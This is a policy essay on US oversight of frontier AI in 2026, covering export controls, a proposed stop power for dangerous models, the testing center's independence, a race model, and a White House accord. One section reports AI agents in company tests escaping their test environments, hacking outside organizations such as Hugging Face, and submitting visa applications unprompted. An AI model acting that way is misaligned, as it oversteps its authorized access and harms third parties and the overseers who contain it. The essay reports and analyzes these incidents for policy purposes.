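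The controls are lawful only if access to a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users send questions to Anthropic's servers and receive answers without seeing the weights or source code. The most detailed legal analysis, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as releasing the technology. The department has said that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

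The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program with a lot of work, yet the rules on release inside the United States exclude finished programs. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably shouldn't count as a release just because they can be used for distillation.

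Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that the answers themselves might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. Writing on 15 June, he found the government's authority plausible. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. It named the models but didn't mention particular answers, which weakens his theory. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, although the restriction covered people from every country. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

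The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The argument may fail because that protection belongs to a different statute from the one Lutnick used. The department lifted the controls a week after the suit, which could leave the main question undecided until the department uses the power again.

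The free speech objection goes beyond export law. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. It is unsettled whether a model's weights count as speech, since they also perform tasks when run. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even so. This is sensible, because a system without them would fail if the courts later decided that weights are speech. The objection is strongest for a developer who publishes weights for others to study, and weaker for a company that sells access to a hacking tool.

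### Altman's distinction between testing and approval

In early June 2026, days after the order and before the controls on Anthropic, Altman visited Washington and asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a launch, according to people familiar with his message, quoted in The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

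The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, but it can't ground an airline. That makes it easier for companies to be candid with its staff. Likewise, AI companies can more easily be candid with testers who have no power over a launch.

If a model passes every test, the company releases it under both Altman's system and an approval system, perhaps a little later if it needs approval. The result is also much the same if testers find a danger and the company agrees to fix it. The systems differ significantly only when testers think a model is dangerous and the company wants to release it anyway. In that case, Altman's proposal lets the company decide. More scientists would make the government's warning more accurate, but the company could still ignore it.

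Public opinion and the fear of lawsuits would restrain most companies most of the time. These pressures are weaker when a rival is about to launch or when the evidence is classified.

Another problem with the distinction is that OpenAI soon ended up waiting for approval even though Congress had not required it. When officials have no lawful power designed for an emergency, they may use one designed for something else, as they did with Anthropic. Other companies will then treat a request as an order. Altman's argument supports keeping testers separate from whoever decides on a release, but it doesn't justify having no rules for that decision.

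An OpenAI executive took a somewhat different position that month, telling Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations and that no single lab should make "that decision unilaterally". Requiring evaluations without requiring approval is coherent, but it leaves open who decides about the third model.

### What a defensible stop power would contain

Congress could deal with a model found dangerous in testing without creating a general licensing system. Companies would not need permission to release models, but the government could stop a particular one under fixed rules. Bills already before Congress would create versions of this power.

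The law should set the threshold before anyone applies it. Finding a way around the safeguards shouldn't be enough to meet it, because testers have found one in every system they have examined. The threshold should instead depend on how serious the resulting harm could be, how broad the weakness is and how much skill it takes to exploit. It should also depend on what the model adds beyond models already available, which was Anthropic's main point in June. That comparison can't be the whole standard, because one careless release would then make every later model of the same ability acceptable. The government can publish the threshold while keeping the test questions secret.

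A stop should be able to take effect immediately and should end automatically, say after 14 days, unless a judge extends it. The Supreme Court required something similar for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that a censor could hold back a film only for a brief, fixed period before a court decided, and that the censor had to prove its case. The June controls lasted 18 days. Officials had spoken of a few weeks, but members of Congress still had to ask what the timeline was.

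The government should give the company written reasons within a day or two, along with the evidence needed to reproduce the problem. Classified details can go to employees with security clearances. This is fairer to the company and makes the public safer, because engineers can't repair a weakness that officials have only described over the phone. The government should also explain in its written reasons why a narrower step would not be enough. It eventually let selected defenders use Mythos 5 again. If it had been required to consider that option first, they might not have lost access for two weeks.

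An appeal should go to a judge who can see the classified evidence, as federal judges already do in some surveillance and terrorism cases. Export controls are a bad model because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency action. A company is left mainly with claims that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Even with a fair appeal, a company might prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, so the law should also require the government to disclose any promises it obtains in return for lifting a stop.

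Equal treatment means applying the same threshold to every model with the same dangerous ability, whoever made it. An official who is in a dispute with a company, or who buys its products, should not decide its case. The rule should also cover open models before their developers publish the weights, since a stop order achieves very little after that. The rule can't bind a Chinese developer that publishes weights from abroad. If such a model already gives attackers the same ability, stopping an American one gives defenders much less extra time, and the government should have to show that this time still justifies the order.

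## Keeping the testing body independent and open

Any rule for stopping a dangerous model depends on testers reporting the danger honestly. The US center gets its models, and many of its specialists, from the companies it tests, while politicians control its budget and its director's job. Either group could lead the center to soften its findings without giving anyone an improper order.

### Capture by the companies

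Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, since a regulated company cares a great deal about each decision and most voters hardly notice. Capture doesn't require bribery. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

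AI testers depend even more on the companies they test. A company that dislikes a report can leave a voluntary agreement or deliver its next model a little later. Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The center could not do its work without such people, so hiring him is not evidence of capture. Transformer credits the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The greater risk is that testers who hope to leave for a job at twice the salary have a reason not to annoy a future employer.

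If companies had captured the center, its reports would probably soften after the companies saw the drafts, and it would save its public criticism for developers that give it nothing. The center's main public evaluations since its 2025 renaming all rate Chinese models. This is consistent with capture, but also with a mandate to watch foreign rivals and with the fact that American companies would share less if the center published everything it learned. A weaker warning sign is that the center describes itself on NIST's website as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, since it is hard to be both an industry's helpful contact and its toughest examiner.

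A few staff rules would reduce the risk. The center could keep new employees away from their former employer's models for two years and stop testers from joining a company they have just tested. It could also record every change a company requests to a draft report, so that an auditor could review those requests later.

### Direction by politicians

An elected government is entitled to set the center's priorities, such as putting hacking tests before tests of political bias. But a test is worthless if officials decide that a particular model should pass it.

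The signs of improper direction are dismissals without a stated reason, subjects that disappear from reports, findings delayed until a convenient moment, and harsher treatment of companies that are out of favor. The center's record in 2026 includes at least the first two. Politicians can also act in an industry's interest. The Brennan Center argued in June that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" and its cuts to agencies undermine trust in its oversight of AI.

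### Money and leadership

ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, that budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. With so little money, the center has to rely on companies and on richer agencies such as the NSA, which limits its independence as well as its output. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. More money from Congress would make the center less dependent on OpenAI, but a donation from the company would make it more dependent.

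Three people have led the center since April 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, led it for four days before the White House removed him. In the August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) described it more mildly, as a change of plan. According to a note on the article, an earlier version reported that Burns was leaving the center altogether.

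His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna wrote in the main text of his letter that Fall had resigned, as ABC News also reported. But in his first question to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. Both accounts may be true, since officials often resign at their superiors' request.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November. Someone who also runs NIST has less time to defend a report that the White House dislikes, and any candidate for the permanent job will know what happened to Burns. One proposal for a new testing office would require the Senate to confirm its director. That would at least bring a public hearing, though the president could normally still dismiss the director.

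### Who the center answers to

The center formally answers to NIST and, through it, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but in practice this has been changing since about April. That month, according to a report relayed by Reuters, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the center with him: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the White House planned to have three senior center officials report to the two men. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

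Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the article carried by ABC News. The informality is itself a problem, because a formal transfer would produce a dated order naming a superior, and Congress would know whom to question. Lutnick currently answers for findings that other people may have reviewed first.

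### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

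The task force's job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, and to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. As the Associated Press reported it, Trump's announcement gave the group no role in testing models. A task force of this kind has no power over companies beyond what its members already hold, but some members hold considerable power. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models the early-access framework covers. Clayton could therefore influence testing without any new authority.

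In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the group and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. ABC News reported that the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Until someone publishes the division of labor, a company disputing a test result could plausibly take its complaint to Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton, and would presumably choose whichever one it expected to be most sympathetic.

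### Whether closeness to the president helps

A tester without legal powers needs influential people to read its reports. White House offices can get companies to act, as in June, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at their request. Testers who worked alongside those offices could explain a finding the same day and correct a misunderstanding before it became policy. Some people also expect the move to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. But Congress sets the budget, so the president's favor would help mainly with the White House's budget request.

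Critics of the move fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so. But suppose the president has just praised a company's new model as proof that America is winning, and a tester finds that it can help an amateur make a toxin. If the tester reports to the president's own staff, it becomes harder to call the risk "serious", and the tester may choose "moderate" without anyone suggesting it. No document would reveal the pressure.

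The White House could get quick advice without gaining control over the findings. Testers would sign and date each finding before they briefed any official, and the center would publish a summary on a schedule the White House couldn't change. Officials who disagreed could publish their reasons. With these rules, it would matter much less where the testers worked.

### The halt in publication

The center's publishing seems to have stopped in stages. Its first evaluations of Chinese models, in 2025, covered censorship as well as ability. Khanna complained in August that the latest ones no longer covered censorship, even though the AI Action Plan directed the center to study it. He also cited reports that the center had been blocked from publishing model assessments. It had still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on July 23, but ABC News reported that by November it had stopped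 publishing its research.

The administration has not explained why. The center may have too few staff to finish reports, since people have left and it lacks a permanent head. Officials may also worry about giving attackers ideas, or may not want to publicize that Chinese models are catching up in hacking. Security can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI tests many of the same models for the same dangers and has kept publishing.

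### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The White House also kept its early-access framework secret, so companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments had to guess what it contained, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026).

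The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and release whatever records the law allowed by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026).

The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. Nearly all of the text was blacked out, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, showed with screenshots. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to:

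- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE;
- the documents that identify the "trusted partners" who get models early;
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

Cairncross's office responded for all the agencies in the suit on 30 October and released no records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the September agreement. But an agreement to narrow a request does not normally waive the government's right to withhold records, so the refusal may not have broken any promise to Protect Democracy.

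Besides national security, the government cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the privacy of internal advice as reasons for withholding the framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny. The claim about internal advice looks weakest, because that protection is mainly for discussion before a decision, and the framework is a finished document that officials have gone over with companies. The government may do better with its security claim, because judges usually defer to officials on what could harm the country. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the claims.

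For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order dated 24 May, which it withheld in full because it includes discussion with government lawyers. It listed no record of the clearinghouse's terms. The messages in which officials told AI labs which partners could have early access to a model begin on 25 June, one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before officials finished the framework for that access.

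Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them, with no outside oversight. He also contends that the framework has no legal authority "of any kind", which overstates the case because the president can tell agencies to invite companies into a voluntary arrangement. The group's argument about favoritism is stronger. Early access to a model that finds security flaws is worth a lot to a bank, and Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that choosing in secret is "fertile ground for corruption". The group has not shown that any official sold or traded access, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such a deal while the records are withheld.

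### What could be published safely

There are security reasons for some of the secrecy. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, or train it to score just under the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities American officials can't measure. If the list of trusted partners were public, thieves would know whom to target for access to an unreleased model, and other attackers would know which hospitals and banks had not had access to it to check their defenses.

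Yet the framework document probably does not contain the test questions, because officials showed it to companies whose models they intend to test. Officials could safely publish the time limits, the access rules, the steps of a review, and how a company can dispute a result. They could also publish a short statement of the legal authority without the lawyers' advice.

The government can keep the names of trusted partners secret if it publishes the criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, write criteria based on the functions a partner performs. A company that runs part of the power grid, for instance, might qualify because of the systems it protects. A rejected applicant could see which criterion it had failed to meet. The government could also publish how many partners it had approved in each industry. If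 nearly all of them were large customers of one AI company, Congress would know to ask why.

### Who can check the testers

Khanna is the senior Democrat on his committee but not its chair, so he could ask Lutnick for answers by 1 September but could not compel them alone. Journalists depend on people willing to talk, and the former officials who spoke to the Associated Press withheld their names to protect current staff. Neither kind of scrutiny covers the tests themselves, many of which use classified material.

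People with security clearances could examine those. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors for the NSA's cyber benchmark from federally funded research and development centers. These organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE, do research for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so the assessors would not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra review would take time. The plan protects well against honest mistakes and capture by companies, but less well against political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose and pay the assessors.

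### A comparison with car safety

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, also tests products that private companies make. It crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards.

| | The US center | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| How it gets a product to test | Companies supply unreleased models voluntarily | It buys cars on the open market |
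| Power over products | None | It sets binding standards, and can order recalls and seek fines |
| Yearly budget | About $10 million | Over $1 billion, much of it for grants to states |
| Publication | Halted in 2026 | Regular crash ratings and recall notices |

Carmakers certify that their own cars meet NHTSA's standards, and the agency steps in when it finds a violation or a dangerous defect. It does not approve cars before they go on sale, so a safety body can have strong powers without a licensing system.

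NHTSA isn't far removed from politics either. It belongs to the Department of Transportation, and the president chooses its head. It went without a Senate-confirmed administrator from January 2017 to May 2022, a far longer vacancy than the AI center's, and kept publishing crash ratings throughout. Federal law requires a new car's window sticker to show those ratings or state that the government has not rated the car, so if an official withheld a bad rating, dealers would see that it was missing. A group funded by insurers also buys and crashes cars, which lets outsiders check the agency's work.

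The comparison with car testing fails where AI testing most needs secrecy and cooperation. NHTSA can buy any car it wants, but AI testers need a company to give them an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Publishing a successful jailbreak also gives readers something to copy, which publishing a crash result doesn't. A star rating for AI models would look much more certain than it was, because testers have nothing like the decades of data linking crash tests to injuries on the road, and their tests can become too easy within a year.

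Those differences justify delaying the release of an AI test's technical details, and withholding some of them permanently, but not hiding that a test took place, when it happened, or whether the developer fixed what the testers found. If the law required developers to publish those facts with each new model, or to state that the government had not tested it, the public would still learn them when the center had no director or the White House didn't want them released.

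## Keeping cooperation going while companies compete

Even an independent tester can receive a model too late to test it properly. Whether a company shares its models early enough depends on how much it would lose from a delay, which depends largely on its rivals.

### Why a careful company might skimp

Suppose a company's managers want to have their next model tested for a month before release. The company bears the whole cost of waiting, since it loses a month of sales and customers who switch to a rival may not come back. The benefit goes to everyone the model might have harmed, most of whom will never buy anything from the company. Investors add to the pressure. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus of September 2026 laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

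The managers may also doubt that waiting would do any good. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model without testing it, the public will face much the same danger either way. This doubt may do more damage than the cost of waiting, because it lets people who care about safety conclude that skimping on testing hurts nobody. Every company can reason this way about the others, so they may all skimp even though each would prefer that nobody did.

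### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a game. Several teams, n of them, race to build the first AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. The rules are:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
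- The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops every precaution adds exactly 1 to its score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

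In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

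s = μ / (en),

or at total safety if μ is at least en.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have won half the time, but with an expected payoff of 0.5, so cutting corners made both worse off and gave neither an advantage.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety level Δ below the leader's level, s, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 can choose a safety level of at most 0.2.

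The paper also covers the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then take more care and weak ones gamble. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
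| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk falls when skill matters more and when teams care less about who wins. More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak team wins by gambling.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest. This matters for government testing because the US center may know how good several rivals' unreleased models are. If that information leaked, a leader who learned a rival was close behind would have a reason to hurry. Keeping one company's results from the others therefore helps safety as well as protecting trade secrets. But secrecy isn't always safer. In the table's third row, where enmity is lower, the race is safer when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only about itself.

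### Assumptions, and adding a regulator

The game has a single race with one winner, and a disaster ruins everyone equally. Real companies release models every few months, so a company that loses one launch can win the next, and companies can respond to a rival's restraint or carelessness. Some testing also improves the product, since customers don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Both facts should make real companies more careful than the teams in the game. But the game counts only the winner's safety, and a real company in third place can also release a model that helps attackers.

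In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added time to a model of this kind. When teams can reach a dominant position quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win, and rules can help. But they found that private and public interests conflict only under certain combinations of risk and timing. In a long race with low risks, forcing everyone to be cautious can leave society worse off by delaying useful technology.

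The 2013 game has no government, but suppose one required the two teams that each chose 0.5 to choose at least 0.9. If both chose 0.9, each would still win half the time, the chance of disaster would fall to 10%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45.

If the rule binds only one team, as a national rule would in an international race, the other team's best response is a safety level of about 0.75. The unregulated team then wins about 64% of the time. The chance of disaster is about 20%, which is higher than under a rule for both teams but much lower than 50%. Even the regulated team gains on average, with an expected payoff of about 0.33, because the race is so much safer.

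A voluntary promise wouldn't have this effect. Once the rival had settled at 0.75, a team free to break its promise would do better by dropping to about 0.65. The rival would respond, and both would slide back toward 0.5. The one-sided rule works only if the rival can see that the government enforces it, and only if the rival fears a disaster as much as the regulated team does.

### A 30-day test and two rivals

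The game measures leads in abstract units, but companies think of them in days. Suppose Company A is 45 days ahead of its domestic rival, Company B, and 120 days ahead of a foreign rival. The government tests A's model for 30 days, the maximum under the June 2026 order.

| Delay before release | A's lead over B | A's lead over the foreign rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 120 days |
| 30 days for A only | 15 days | 90 days |
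| 30 days for A and B | 45 days | 90 days |
| 10 days for A and B, with 20 days of testing in parallel | 45 days | 110 days |
| 90 days for A only | 45 days behind | 30 days |
| 90 days for A and B | 45 days | 30 days |

If only company A submits to the test, it loses two thirds of its lead at home. The best argument for a national rule is that a company willing to be tested would no longer lose customers at home for it.

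The foreign rival gains the same 30 days on A whether A tests voluntarily or because of a rule. Foreign competition is therefore an argument against long tests, but only a weak one against requiring short ones. It has some force because a rule would also delay B. If B would otherwise have skipped the test, the rule would cut its lead over the foreign rival from 75 days to 45.

The length of the delay matters a great deal. An earlier draft of the June order allowed 90 days, enough to put a company well behind a competitor if it alone had to wait. Fortune (2026) suggested that officials may have considered a longer period too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

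The effect on A's lead also depends on whether the delays add up. If a test holds up only the release, A's engineers can start on the next model during the test, and the lead stays at 90 days however many models the government tests. If each test also holds up work on the next model by 30 days, four tests use up the 120-day lead. Testing in parallel with development reduces both kinds of delay. In the example, testers spend 20 days on a nearly finished version and only the last 10 on the final one. This saves less time if engineers make major changes near the end, because the testers then have to repeat some of their work.

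If the foreign rival relies partly on distilling A's released models, a later release by A would slow it down too, so A's lead would shrink by less than 30 days.

### Shorter tests and matching clauses

Companies have reduced the time they allow for testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is probably part of the explanation, since a computer can now run in hours tests that used to take people weeks. But people find some dangers only after experimenting with a model for a long time, and automated tests don't replace that.

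Company safety policies provide firmer evidence because they are in writing. Some let the company loosen its precautions if rivals do not take similar ones. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind similarly said in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

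In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its stated reason concerned what happens if one developer pauses and others do not.

A matching clause, which lets a company loosen its safeguards if its rivals' are weaker, is realistic about competition, since a company that promised never to respond to its rivals might break the promise. But these clauses let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. They also rely on each company's judgment of its rivals' safeguards, which it can see only from outside. A company that underestimates those safeguards may loosen its own unnecessarily, and its rivals could then cite the change when they loosen theirs.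 A better clause would also commit each company to stricter precautions once named rivals adopt them.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

News emerged in July 2026 that two OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. MacRumors (2026) reported that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Anthropic found that Claude had done something similar, and in early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation.

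Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, writes that this incident prompted the first action by the White House's new AI task force.

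*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) connects the hacking to competition. It describes labs racing to build ever more powerful systems and calls the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all". The link is plausible, especially since OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which isn't competing to bring products to market, had a similar accident in July. Some of the trouble must therefore come from the difficulty of containing capable agents, which would remain even if every company slowed down.

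These accidents happened during testing, before any launch or apart from one. An agreement that gives the government access to a model shortly before release would do little to prevent them. To reduce this risk, a shared standard would have to cover how companies isolate and monitor models that only their own staff are using. OpenAI has since adopted some of these measures. For Astra, it monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before wider use inside the company, wrote Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. (Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend.)

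### The argument over slowing down

On 4 June 2026, before any of these disclosures, Anthropic proposed that the leading AI companies work out a coordinated way to pause development. It wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and warned that people might otherwise lose control of the technology. Anthropic would support a pause only if other leading developers joined it and outsiders could verify that everyone had stopped (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI*, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University, the reasoning is that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world safer, so both American and Chinese laboratories would have to take part.

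The proposal had two difficulties. Critics were not convinced that AI was as close to designing its own successors as Anthropic suggested, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Also, nobody had a good way to enforce a pause. Large data centers are easy to find, but an inspector outside one can't tell whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

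Companies that agree among themselves to delay their products may also break antitrust law, which gives them another reason to want the government involved. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, asked the US government in late July to help build the tools a slowdown would need.

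OpenAI had argued for a different approach in June, yet it was the first of the two companies to slow down on its own. In early August it delayed Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some other model work later that month, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, and its June proposal supported a pause only if others joined. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September because he thought neither the company nor its competitors were acting responsibly.

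On 28 September OpenAI stopped rolling out another model because it was worried about safety. Altman told CNBC the next day that the company was pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. He also said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions confidently, though it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

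OpenAI's decision to delay Astra is evidence against the bleakest view of the race. A leading company slowed down without being legally required to, while its closest rival publicly declined to do the same. But it's unclear how much the delay hurt OpenAI. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after news of the delay, which is about as long as a government test under the June order. OpenAI had also just had a very public accident, and another might have hurt it more than a late launch. A company with no recent accident and a closer rival might have decided differently.

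OpenAI doesn't think restraint by individual companies will be enough. In his September post, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and said OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards with or without government support.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the government's main response to the accidents. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US center, is not among the signatories. As Mascellino describes the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should take four steps:

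1. Set up internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent unintended hacking.
2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems get fixed.

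The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord states that turning the steps into law may make sense later, but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores them. The four steps don't include government testing or a waiting period before release, so a company could carry out all four without delaying its launch.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors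 to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Companies might still face a penalty from outside the accord. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord could face a case for deceiving consumers, though the risk would be much lower for a company that said nothing.

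Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept, not the only thing the companies would do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That is a fair point when companies are competing, because a modest standard that every leading company accepts can do more than a strict one that half of them refuse. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. David Sacks was more enthusiastic, crediting the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

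Amodei also called the accord a start and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, objected that only legal liability, regulation and changing the race dynamics would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues, who collected several of these reactions, noted that companies were already doing some of what the accord asks.

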